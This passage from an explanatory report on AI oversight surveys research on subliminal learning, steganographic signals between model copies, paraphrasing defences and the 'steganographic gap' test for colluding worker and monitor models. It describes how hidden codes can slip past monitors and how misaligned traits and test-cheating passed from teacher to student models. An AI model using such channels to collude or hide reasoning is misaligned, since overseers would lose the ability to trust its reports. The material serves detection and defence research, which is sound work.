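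One Gemini session seems to have resolved the ambiguity the way another expected. But Gemini may just be the best of the three models at this kind of puzzle. Tailor and colleagues identified some of the patterns only after examining the answers, and they treat this part of the work as exploratory. A fair comparison would need an equal number of answers in which another model had resolved the ambiguity in its own way.

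Models other than Gemini could often recover more of its hidden messages once they were told the pattern. On 72 of Gemini's answers, Claude-Haiku-4.5 went from 5 recovered messages to 57 when its instructions described the pattern, and GPT-5.4-mini went from 16 to 30. An overseer who discovers such a pattern can therefore teach it to another model, at least in part.

Gemini's reading was less exact than its score suggests. Tailor and colleagues altered 58 answers so that the hidden message changed by one letter. Gemini returned the new message in four cases and the old one in 44, apparently because it recognised the intended phrase. Two copies may therefore communicate partly because they make the same predictions. A person who decoded the text letter by letter would sometimes read it more accurately but recover less of what the sender meant.

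## Associations that copies share through training

The phrases that Gemini restored in altered messages were ordinary English, so a person might have guessed them too. But training also gives a model associations that no person would guess, such as one between owls and particular three-digit numbers. All copies of the model share these associations, which can carry a preference from one model to another through text that never mentions it.

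### A teacher, a student and lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave this effect its name. They began with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student, and proceeded in five steps:

1. They gave the teacher a trait, for example through a standing instruction that it loved owls.
2. They showed the teacher short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them.
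3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
4. They fine-tuned the student on the remaining answers, which means they trained it further so that it would write similar numbers. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

A student model trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time. Students whose teachers had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 per cent of the time, so the preference did not come simply from training on numbers.

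Cloud and colleagues also tested a harmful trait, using a misaligned model as the teacher. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its answers, but the student still became misaligned. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only what was correct and looked harmless. The student again became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

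### Who can read the numbers

The trait usually did not pass to a student based on a different model. A teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed its favourite animal to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Traits generally did not pass between different OpenAI models either. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same earlier weights.

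*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature in April 2026, states the condition slightly more loosely. Teacher and student need the same "or behaviourally matched" starting models, so different starting weights do not rule out the effect if the two models behave alike to begin with.

Cloud and colleagues looked through many of the teachers' answers and found no sign of the traits. Language models asked to classify the data could not reliably detect the traits either. Putting the data into a model's context as examples, without any training, also did not reliably reveal them. A monitor is in much the same position, because it reads the worker's output in its context and its weights do not change. However, a context holds far fewer examples than a training set, and a model that cannot identify a trait might still be slightly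 influenced by it.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between unrelated models, so the barrier is not absolute. It also discusses an experiment in which the teacher answered ordinary questions instead of continuing lists of numbers, and researchers removed every answer that mentioned what it preferred. The preference still reached other model families. Later investigation found subtle traces of it in the remaining answers, and both people and language models could often identify it by reading them. So when a trait reaches an unrelated model, the text may contain signs of it that an outsider could find.

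### Why training on numbers changes other answers

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why shared starting weights matter. If teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its number output is *a* + *b*, and its owl output is just *b*. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. Training the teacher to favor owls raises its *b* to 0.1, so both its outputs are now 0.1. The student is trained only on the teacher's number output, so its *a* + *b* has to rise from 0 to 0.1. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to how much it affects the error. Both weights affect the number output equally, so each rises to 0.05. The student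 now matches the teacher's number output exactly, and its owl output has risen to half the teacher's.

Suppose instead that the student is a different model, whose owl output depends on a third weight, *c*. The same training would make its numbers match the teacher's but leave its owl output at 0. Real models have billions of weights, but the principle is similar. Their number and owl outputs depend on some of the same weights, and those shared weights differ from model to model.

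In the general case, let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix of how much each output depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. When the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this direction with *d* measures how far the student moves the teacher's way. It equals the squared length of *Jd*, which cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, if *Jd* is zero, does not move at all.

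Madl (2026) points out in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the theorem establishes whether transfer can happen but not how much will occur. The theorem also covers only a single small step, whereas the students in these experiments took many.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network extra outputs with no meaning and trained one copy, the teacher, only on its digit outputs. They trained a student with the same starting weights to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised digits well above chance, although its training had included no images of digits and none of the teacher's digit outputs.

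### Numbers tied to owls

The theorem does not identify which numbers carry the trait. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of an unrelated one. A language model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than internal values from which to compute their scores, so it can't adjust every score independently, and some tokens rise and fall together. An instruction to love owls would then make certain numbers slightly more common, and training a student to write those numbers would make "owl" more likely.

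In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) summarise evidence that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and that prompting a model with "087" can make it favour owls. The link therefore also works in reverse, without any training. But such a prompt can make the number far more prominent than it would be in a list. For example, in a later test of entanglement in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tell the model that it loves the number.

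To test entanglement, Madl trained students to imitate a teacher that favoured a certain company, but left the company's name out of everything the students had to match. The students' probability of giving the name still rose to 0.40 on average. The effect collapsed when he edited the model so that the name's score no longer moved with those of related tokens, but not when he made random edits of the same size. This is good evidence that entanglement can pass on a trait. However, the mechanism Madl found did not require shared starting weights, so this kind of entanglement may not be limited to copies.

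Entangled tokens also can't be the whole explanation. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the trait still transferred after Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a few places in each list where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers. Zhao and Zhong tested whether two measures of entanglement predicted which traits transfer. Across twelve settings, the correlations with actual transfer ranged from −0.13 to 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their measures used only the first number of each answer, so they could have missed patterns later in the answer.

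Blank and colleagues examined the models' activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers a model computes while working out its next token. Telling the teacher model to love cats shifts its activations in roughly the same direction whatever the task, and researchers can reproduce the shift by adding a fixed set of numbers, known as a steering vector, to the activations. The shift also changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student trained on those written numbers learns a similar shift, and with it a preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher but left the instruction in place, almost none of the preference transferred to the student.

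This account also explains why the trait seldom reaches a different model. Two models may both have a direction for cats, but its side effects on numbers differ. Adding a model's own steering vector helped it predict the numbers a copy of itself had written under the instruction. When Blank and colleagues added the corresponding vector to OLMo, a model from another developer, OLMo became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Zhao and Zhong's results also support this explanation. In the same twelve settings, a measure based on steering had correlations with transfer of 0.35 to 0.81.

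### A dispute over the training method

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a shortcut many researchers use to fine-tune models. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. A model stores its weights in large tables. If a table has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust all 16 million entries separately. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying a table of 4,000 rows and *r* columns by one of *r* rows and 4,000 columns, where *r* is the rank. At rank 8, there are only 64,000 numbers to adjust.

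Nief and colleagues trained students at many ranks on 10,000 answers per teacher. Transfer was strongest at medium ranks and weak at very low and high ranks. It disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of the three models they tried. If these were the only results, the effect would be evidence about low-rank fine-tuning, a training shortcut, but would be little evidence about what copies generally share.

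Feng and colleagues replied in November 2026. Nief and colleagues had compared all ranks at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly, and the effect declined steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named the teacher's favourite, cats, 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats.

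The examples had to be different from one another. High-rank students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 examples showed a weaker preference for cats than students trained twice on 25,800 different ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with a lot of freedom can memorise a small set of lists, while a student with less freedom, or more lists to learn, does better by learning the preference for cats, the simple change behind all the lists.

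Feng and colleagues therefore seem to have refuted the claim that the effect needs LoRA. But they chose the learning rates that produced the strongest transfer, so their figures show what can happen under favourable conditions more than what usually happens. The effect also varies widely between models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method, in which an instruction gives the teacher its trait, produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

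#### The same student under a different instruction

Another finding by Nief and colleagues matters more for a worker and a monitor. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, under a standing instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". After training, 97.9 per cent of the student's answers mentioned wolves under that instruction, compared with 0.9 per cent when the instruction called it Qwen. Before training, 8.9 per cent of its answers had mentioned them.

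Feng and colleagues' reply does not settle this point, because they tested their students under the same default instruction they used in training. The effect sometimes survives a change of instructions, but it usually becomes much weaker. Since a worker and a monitor have different instructions, even a preference in their shared weights might affect only one of them.

### What gets through

A student can pick up a vaguer trait than its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers a favourite from a set of 30 colours, animals or cities, then measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each answer in the set. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases (75.3 per cent), some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

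The other answer often belonged to the same group, such as another shade of green or a city in the same region. These groupings were partly the same across five models, which suggests that the models share some associations with each other and with people. People can also see that emerald is close to green, but the connection between these colours and particular numbers is private to copies of Qwen.

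Amjith and colleagues found that a student may learn the subject of its teacher's preference without learning whether the preference is positive or negative. They trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from one that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the two groups named cats 42 and 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. But students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named them as favourites. A colluding monitor would need to know whether a mark meant "approve this" or "reject this", and a channel that sometimes loses the difference between love and hate would be a poor way to convey that.

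More complicated traits can transfer in some circumstances. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), who include three of the original researchers, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on that teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with a female name and on none of those with a male name. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at a chess game tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

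The French rule is the closest of these results to a convention, because it links a signal to a response and neither appears in the training data. A worker and a monitor would need this kind of rule, but the student failed to follow it more than three-quarters of the time. Dubiński and colleagues also needed more than a modest collection of text to transfer the rule, using either the teacher's probabilities for each token or 4.5 million lists of numbers. They caution that the amount of transfer is sensitive to the set-up and that their students always fell short of the teacher.

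### From trained students to running copies

These teachers passed on the trait as a side effect of generating numbers, and none of them needed to intend it. Some were instructed to fill their answers with their love for the animal, which could look like a request to send a message. But the trait still transferred when Blank and colleagues dropped that instruction and shifted the teacher's activations directly.

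The students also needed many of those numbers. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. Suppose a love of owls doubles the frequency of 087 from one in a thousand numbers to two in a thousand. In 10,000 lists of ten numbers each, 087 would appear about 200 times instead of 100, which is easy to detect. A single list would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing 087 instead of 1 per cent, so a reader could learn almost nothing from it. A monitor reading one program is in the same position as someone reading a single list.

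A worker that wanted to signal could write 087 on purpose, which would be much easier to notice, but it would have to know that its copies connect that number with owls. Subliminal learning does not require this knowledge, because training adjusts the weights to fit the connection. In the word game, copies of some models could pass a bit without further training, but they had been instructed to send and look for a signal. It is unclear whether they used private associations like this one.

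People have nothing equivalent. No two people start with identical brains, and nobody can give a person a liking for owls by training them on lists of numbers written by someone who has it. Human players in a collusion game can't use associations that only an exact duplicate would share and that neither player could put into words. A human game leaves out this possibility, so it could make the oversight look safer than it is. How much safer depends on whether running copies can use such associations, and the failure of the in-context test gives some reason to doubt that they can.

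The experiments apply more directly when a developer updates the monitor. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. If the next monitor starts from the same model as the worker and learns from thousands of the worker's programs, it may pick up traits that no reviewer could see in those programs. Training on rewards can create a different problem. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) found that badly specified rewards can lead models to develop hidden signals that nobody designed.

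Unlike an ordinary reader, the developer can compare the weights before and after training. Amjith and colleagues did this for 30 students and ranked 12,688 English words by how strongly the change in weights pointed towards each. The hidden trait came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all of them. For students of cat-loving teachers, the top word was "kitten". A trait that is invisible in the numbers can therefore be quite easy to find in the weights. But this method tests for words and short phrases, and it might miss a rule such as answering in French when a woman's name appears.

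## Testing for hidden content by rewording and by comparing readers

Overseers who don't know which word or rule to look for in a model's weights can still test the messages it writes. They can reword a message before it reaches the reader and see whether the reader does worse. They can also give the message to two equally able readers, only one of whom might know a code, and see whether that reader does better. Researchers have tried both tests mainly on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is in effect a message from the model to itself.

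### How much gets past a paraphraser

A paraphraser is a trusted person or model that rewords a message before passing it on. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They doubted that the models of the time could hide much unaided, so they built the hiding methods themselves, and the writer and reader shared each method in advance. They reasoned that if rewording defeats codes stronger than a model could devise, it should also defeat the model's own codes.

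In each trial, the writer hid a random string of bits in the answer to an everyday request or a mathematics question. GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded the answer, and the reader tried to recover the bits. GPT-4, a stronger model, had written many of the answers. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a weaker paraphraser because it is less likely to understand and preserve a hidden message. Rewording almost always left fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per 1,000 characters. For comparison, the answers that Llama 2, which some of the hiding methods used, gave to the everyday requests had about 780 bits of entropy.

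Rewording made answers to everyday requests about 8 per cent worse when GPT-4 judged them, but made the mathematics answers only slightly worse. Roger and Greenblatt also warn that later models might exploit irregularities in language that no programmer would think of. And if the best model is far more capable than any model that overseers trust to reword its text, the trusted model may badly damage the text.

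#### The paraphraser as noise

Suppose a writer uses one synonym for yes and another for no, and the paraphraser swaps them 30 per cent of the time. The reader gets 70 per cent of the answers right, but doesn't know which ones, and would have got half of them right by guessing. If the paraphraser swaps each word independently with probability *p*, the channel capacity is:

*C* = 1 − *p* log₂(1/*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

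For *p* = 0.3, this is 1 − 0.52 − 0.36, or about 0.12 bits per choice.

| How often the paraphraser swaps the words | Capacity per choice |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 50% | 0 |
| Always | 1 bit |

If a message is hidden in the choice between "total" and a synonym, a paraphraser that always swaps the two words leaves the message intact, because a reader who discovers the swap can reverse it. Swapping them at random, with probability one half each time, erases the message, as does always writing "total".

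At a capacity of 0.12 bits per choice, a writer using the most efficient coding needs eight or nine choices for each bit that arrives reliably. A writer can also simply repeat the same choice 25 times, and a reader who goes with the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But repeating a choice makes it easier for an overseer to find by counting words.

Developers use the same principle openly in watermarks. A text watermark is a faint statistical pattern that lets someone with the right software recognise text from a particular model. Roger and Greenblatt explain that it usually has to convey only one bit reliably: whether the model wrote the text. The pattern can run through the whole text, so changing some of the words weakens it without necessarily removing it. Some researchers have designed watermarks to survive rewording or tested them against it. When Roger and Greenblatt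 adapted two watermarking methods to carry longer messages, rewording left less than 1 bit per answer. Those methods also needed direct access to the model's word probabilities, which a worker writing a program does not have.

### Whether a model's reasoning loses value when reworded

A paraphraser can also serve as a test. If a model does worse after someone rewords its reasoning, the exact wording may have contained something useful. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, published in 2025, applied this idea to an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A scratchpad is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The test had four steps:

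1. Anthropic collected 10,000 scratchpads in which the model had solved mathematics problems correctly.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded them in a common, standard style, with some randomness.
3. Anthropic fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version before it learned to reason in this way, on the original scratchpads and another copy on the reworded ones.
4. It compared the two copies on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

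Models trained on the original scratchpads and models trained on reworded ones had very similar accuracy, so the original wording does not seem to have contained much hidden reasoning that the model needed. The content of the scratchpads did matter, since models trained on empty scratchpads, or on scratchpads that just counted from 1 to 3,000, did poorly.

Anthropic also tried a cruder way to break any hidden code, by deleting random words from the scratchpads before training. Removing 5 per cent of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and removing 20 per cent lowered it a lot. But the loss was about the same for original and reworded scratchpads, so it probably came from the damage to the text.

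A more direct test would be to reword each paragraph while the model is still working, so that it has to continue from someone else's wording. In an exploratory trial, asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks lowered its accuracy by 7 per cent, even without any rewording. A model may therefore do worse on this test just because of the instruction to use blocks.

Thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic repeated the training test on the model of that name, released in February 2026, and again found no loss of performance.

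A model that passes this test could still send a short message to a copy. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models learn to hide a known message more easily than to reason in hidden form. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, found that current frontier models cannot sustain reasoning and hiding at the same time.

### Signals in the meaning of a message

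A paraphraser may change the words of a message but has to keep its meaning. The wartime censor could replace "dead" with "deceased" but not with "alive". Using "deceased" would destroy a signal that depended on the exact word but preserve one that depended on the father's death.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested this with summaries of loan applications. They trained a Qwen model to signal in each summary which of two groups the applicant belonged to. In a separate session, the same model read the summary and accepted or rejected the loan. The applicant's group always determined the right decision, but their finances predicted it only about 70 per cent of the time.

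Anwar and colleagues trained the model on six signals, two each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning of the summaries. They then tried a light paraphraser, adapted from Anthropic's, and a heavy one instructed to disrupt every possible hidden signal while keeping the meaning. The table shows how often the reader made the right decision.

| Signal | Original summary | Light rewording | Heavy rewording |
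|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first signal | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second signal | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice of words | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Form of sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first signal | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second signal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The light paraphraser fully removed only one of the six signals. The heavy one greatly weakened all four signals in formatting and wording, but hardly affected the two in meaning. One of those two was whether a summary interpreted the same facts favourably or unfavourably, which a faithful paraphraser has to preserve because it is part of what the summary says.

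The heavy paraphraser also damaged the content. A language model compared 600 originals with their reworded versions and flagged 16 per cent as having lost or changed information, against about 3 per cent for the light paraphraser. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, 12 years in a job became "a decade and a half". When Anwar and colleagues reworded summaries with no hidden signal, a separate reader rejected 59 per cent of the loans it should have rejected, down from 67 per cent. Vague wording had removed some of the reasons for rejecting them.

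Anwar and colleagues conclude that either result of Anthropic's test is ambiguous. If accuracy holds up, the model may have used no code, or a code may have survived the rewording. If accuracy falls, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning. This criticism is weaker for mathematics than for loan summaries because, as they acknowledge, a calculation probably leaves the model less choice about what to say. They also planted their signals deliberately, and codes that develop by accident may be less distinct and easier to destroy, so their experiment shows that rewording can fail but not how often it would.

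#### Rewording a program

Programs are hard to paraphrase. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two instructions that might work equally well in either order. A writer could choose the order to send a signal, but a paraphraser that doesn't understand the rest of the program can't safely swap them. Overseers could require a standard style that leaves fewer such choices. They could also remove comments before the monitor reads the code, though that might make honest mistakes harder to spot.

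Roger and Greenblatt also considered a paraphraser and a reader that are equally good at detecting hidden signals. A signal gets through when the reader detects it and the paraphraser doesn't. If each detects it with probability *q*, independently of the other, this happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which can be as high as one in four. A second copy of the reader would probably not be independent. It would tend to detect the same signals, so it would be an excellent paraphraser if the overseers could trust it to remove them.

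Rewording may also make people better stand-ins for colluding models. A good paraphraser removes much of the signal in word frequencies, the kind people are worst at using. The remaining signal is mostly in the choice of what to mention and how to interpret it. People have plenty of experience with that kind of signalling, and the spectrum bidders kept doing it without coded digits. A collusion game with a paraphraser between the players is therefore closer to the AI case than a game without one. However, the examples and interpretations that come to mind first would still be different for human players than for copies of a model, and rewording does not remove the tendencies those copies share.

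### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that, unlike rewording, leaves the message unchanged and compares its effect on two readers. The receiver may know the code. The sentinel is a trusted reader with similar abilities who does not know it. An auditor gives both a task with known answers and scores each reader with and without the message.

The improvement in a reader's score is the amount of usable information the message gives that reader. If *I*_rec is the receiver's improvement and *I*_sen is the sentinel's, the steganographic gap is:

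Gap = *I*_rec − *I*_sen

Normalised gap = (*I*_rec − *I*_sen) / *I*_rec

Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent and the sentinel's from 40 to 50 per cent. The improvements are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75. This means the sentinel misses three-quarters of the improvement that the receiver gets from the message. If both readers improved by 40 points, the gap would be zero.

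Unlike Cachin's measure, this one does not require knowing what normal text looks like. It can also detect a code with normal word frequencies, because a code is only useful if the receiver acts on the message. The size of the gap depends on how much the hidden content helps with the task, not on how much hidden content there is. A watermark that only identifies the model leaves the gap at zero, since knowing the source of a text doesn't help either reader solve a mathematics problem.

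Auditors can use the measure when three conditions hold. They must be able to intercept the message and show it to both readers, observe the readers' responses without letting them cause harm, and see the effect of the message within the test. The first two conditions usually hold for a monitor's report on a program. The third fails if the monitor receives an instruction now and acts on it next month.

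#### What the experiments found

Anwar and colleagues first checked whether the gap grows as a message becomes harder for the sentinel to read. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights wrote out its reasoning on mathematics, science and coin-flip problems. The same model, acting as the receiver, always saw the original text, while the sentinel saw a version with some words in a simple cipher. When the sentinel was another copy of the model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them in cipher. Because the researchers did the enciphering, this was a check on the measure and not evidence that the model could hide anything.

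They then trained models to track a series of coin flips using codewords for heads and tails. One model learned a codebook of two words, another learned a codebook of four words that included those two, and a third used ordinary language.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large codebook | No codebook | 0.92 |
| Large codebook | Small codebook | 0.29 |
| Small codebook | No codebook | 0.70 |

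When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the gap was about zero. The sentinel lacked two of the receiver's codewords in both the second and third rows, yet the gaps were very different. A sentinel that has part of a code may be able to infer much of the rest, so the number of codewords it lacks is a poor predictor of how much it will decode.

When Anwar and colleagues made the sentinels reason for longer about each message, the sentinels more often worked out the codewords' meanings from scratch, and the gap shrank. The researchers also trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly closed the gap by making the text clearer to the sentinel while preserving the receiver's information. Overseers could use a paraphraser like this to translate messages for a monitor's other readers.

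The gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words but not the numbers in reasoning about mathematics. A sentinel could still use the numbers to find the answer, so the gap was near zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was to detect whether the text contained a remark about being in a test, because the evidence was in the enciphered words.

The method detected all six loan signals, including the two that rewording had barely affected. The receiver was right every time and the sentinel between 48 and 74 per cent of the time, leaving gaps of 27 to 52 points. Anwar and colleagues compared final accuracy here, which gives the same gap as long as both readers would do equally well without the summary.

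Part of the largest gap came from an unfamiliar style rather than a hidden message. The summaries with one of the formatting signals were longer and more tentative than those the sentinel had trained on, and it accepted nearly all the loans. When Anwar and colleagues let it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from about 48 to 65 per cent.

#### Limits

A positive gap shows that the receiver can use something the sentinel can't, but not that anyone hid it deliberately. A message can also contain hidden information when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues proved that, for any finite list of tasks, a message can contain hidden information that makes no difference to any task on the list but would help with another. Adding tasks can therefore reduce what the test misses but can't guarantee that it misses nothing.

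A message may also be useful only alongside other information. Suppose the hidden bit means "do the opposite of what the log shows". A monitor tested without the log gains nothing from the bit, so the gap is zero, but the bit becomes useful once the monitor has its usual log. Auditors therefore need to test the monitor with everything it will have in real use.

Badly chosen prompts can make either reader look less capable than it is. The receiver might also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be harder here than in an ordinary test, because a receiver that ignored the message would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it would have to match the performance of a sentinel whose identity it may not know, or of several sentinels at once.

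#### Testing a monitor

All of these experiments used one model as both writer and reader, but Anwar and colleagues note that the method extends easily to separate agents. Applying it to a worker and a monitor is harder, because a colluding monitor uses the message to make its report worse. If the task is to find the flaw in a program, the worker's mark would lower the monitor's score, and the gap would have the wrong sign.

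A better task is to identify where a flaw came from. Suppose overseers instruct a worker to cheat, collect 50 flawed programs from it, and plant similar flaws in 50 other programs. They count each pass from the monitor as a guess that the flaw came from the worker, and each warning as a guess that it came from the overseers. Guessing blindly would give 50 right out of 100. A colluding monitor might pass 45 of the worker's programs and only 5 of the overseers', which would give 45 + 45, or 90 right. A sentinel that passed 15 of each would get 15 + 35, or 50 right, which is 40 points lower.

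The monitor can avoid this gap only by treating its partner's programs like everyone else's, which means it isn't colluding, at least during the test. But the overseers' flaws have to resemble the worker's closely. If they are cruder, an honest monitor that is better than the sentinel at finding crude flaws would also produce a gap. A worker told to cheat may also behave differently from one that cheats on its own initiative.

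### People as sentinels

A sentinel should have the same ability as the receiver and differ only in lacking the code. A person used as the sentinel for a language model differs from it in both ability and knowledge of the code, so the gap between their results reflects both differences.

The difference in ability between readers can create a gap in their accuracy even when a message contains no hidden code. Anwar and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which the message is only a noisy clue to a yes-or-no answer. A receiver that uses the clue properly is right 69 per cent of the time, and a sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50 per cent of the time, which leaves a gap of 19 points. Similarly, a long and complicated program might raise a model's accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent and a tired reviewer's from 40 to 50, the same figures as in the earlier example.

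The mathematics text with enciphered words is a real example of this problem. Most people would find it unreadable, but a language model could still use the numbers, and the normalised gap between models of equal ability never exceeded 0.15. A person serving as sentinel might have reported a strong code where another model found the answer stated openly.

A difference in ability can also hide a code. Suppose a message raises the receiver's score from 70 to 90 per cent, with 15 of those 20 points coming from hidden content. A person who starts at 40 per cent might reach 60 using only the open content, because they had more to learn from it. Both improve by 20 points, so the gap between their gains is zero. Anwar and colleagues saw a similar effect with a smaller Qwen model as sentinel. When little of the text was in cipher, the smaller model gained more from the text than the receiver did,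 so the gap was negative.

An experimenter could partly correct for this by also giving both readers messages known to be innocent. If the gap between the readers is 30 points on the suspect messages and 17 on innocent ones of similar difficulty, only the remaining 13 points need explaining. But this correction requires trusted examples of normal writing, which the measure was supposed to avoid, and it assumes that the person's disadvantage is the same on both sets.

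Anwar and colleagues suggest that people are still the right fixed reference if the purpose of oversight is to keep a model's reasoning understandable to people. A gap would then mean that the text contains useful information that human overseers can't extract, and they would want to know this whether the cause was a secret code or the model's greater ability. But it would be a mistake to report such a gap as evidence of collusion.

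In a game where people play the colluders, finding a suitable sentinel is much easier. The experimenter can recruit one pool of players, choose at random who learns the code, and use the rest as sentinels. With enough players, the two groups will have about the same average ability, so any large gap will come from the code. The game would measure quite accurately how well people hide messages from other people. The experimenter can't split copies of a model this way if the code is in the weights, because every copy has it.

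### Finding a sentinel when the code comes from training

Using another copy of the receiver as the sentinel can miss hidden content, because the copy has the same abilities and can read any code the receiver can. In the coin-flip experiment, identical models always had a gap of about zero, even when both knew the code. If a worker and a monitor shared a code through their training, using a third copy as the sentinel would therefore give a gap of zero even if nobody else could read the code.

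The receiver's base model can also serve as the sentinel. It keeps the associations from before the receiver's later training but lacks any code the receiver picked up during it. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to describe some loan applicants in a positive tone and others in a negative one, then used its base model as the sentinel. Both reached about 88 per cent accuracy on the loan decision, so there was no positive gap. The researchers conclude that the code relied on a tendency the two models shared, and they suspect that all language models share it. If so, the code isn't secret, since any capable reader can follow it. Anwar and colleagues also report that when Farquhar and colleagues trained a model for longer on a similar task, it eventually switched to a code its base model could not read.

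Even if a base model can read the signal, the auditor still doesn't know which other readers can. In a test with GPT-4.1 trained to write its reasoning in cipher, sentinels built on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than sentinels built on GPT-5. Shared habits may have helped the GPT-4.1 sentinels read the cipher, though Anwar and colleagues also suggest that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have reduced its performance. If shared habits are the explanation, the models most closely related to the receiver are the most likely to read a private code and so make it look public.

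An equally able model from another developer would not have the receiver's private associations, but it would have different strengths and might struggle with an unfamiliar style, as the loan sentinel did. Auditors can reduce this problem by testing several such models, including some stronger than the receiver, and giving each one time to reason. They should count a model's failures only if it matches the receiver on ordinary text. If a copy of the receiver understands the message and every outside model fails, a difference in ability becomes a less plausible explanation.

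For associations like those between owls and numbers, the ideal sentinel would be a model trained on the same data in the same way but from different random starting weights. It would have similar abilities and similar knowledge of public facts, but many of its accidental associations would be different. Cloud and colleagues found that traits seldom pass between models with different starting weights, which gives some reason to think this would work. The sentinel might still share any convention that came from the data. Training a second frontier model to serve as a sentinel would be very expensive, but researchers could try the idea on small models.

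Auditors could also look for the code inside the model. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) explores this approach with a model trained to reason in a cipher. Because the auditor can examine the receiver itself, nobody has to find a second reader of equal ability who lacks the code.

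## Why one leaked bit can be enough

Overseers who can't find every hidden signal can still try to limit how much information each signal carries. A worker that can get only one bit past them can't send its partner a plan. Computer security has relied on limits like this for decades, but whether they also limit the damage depends on who sends the bit.

### The confinement problem

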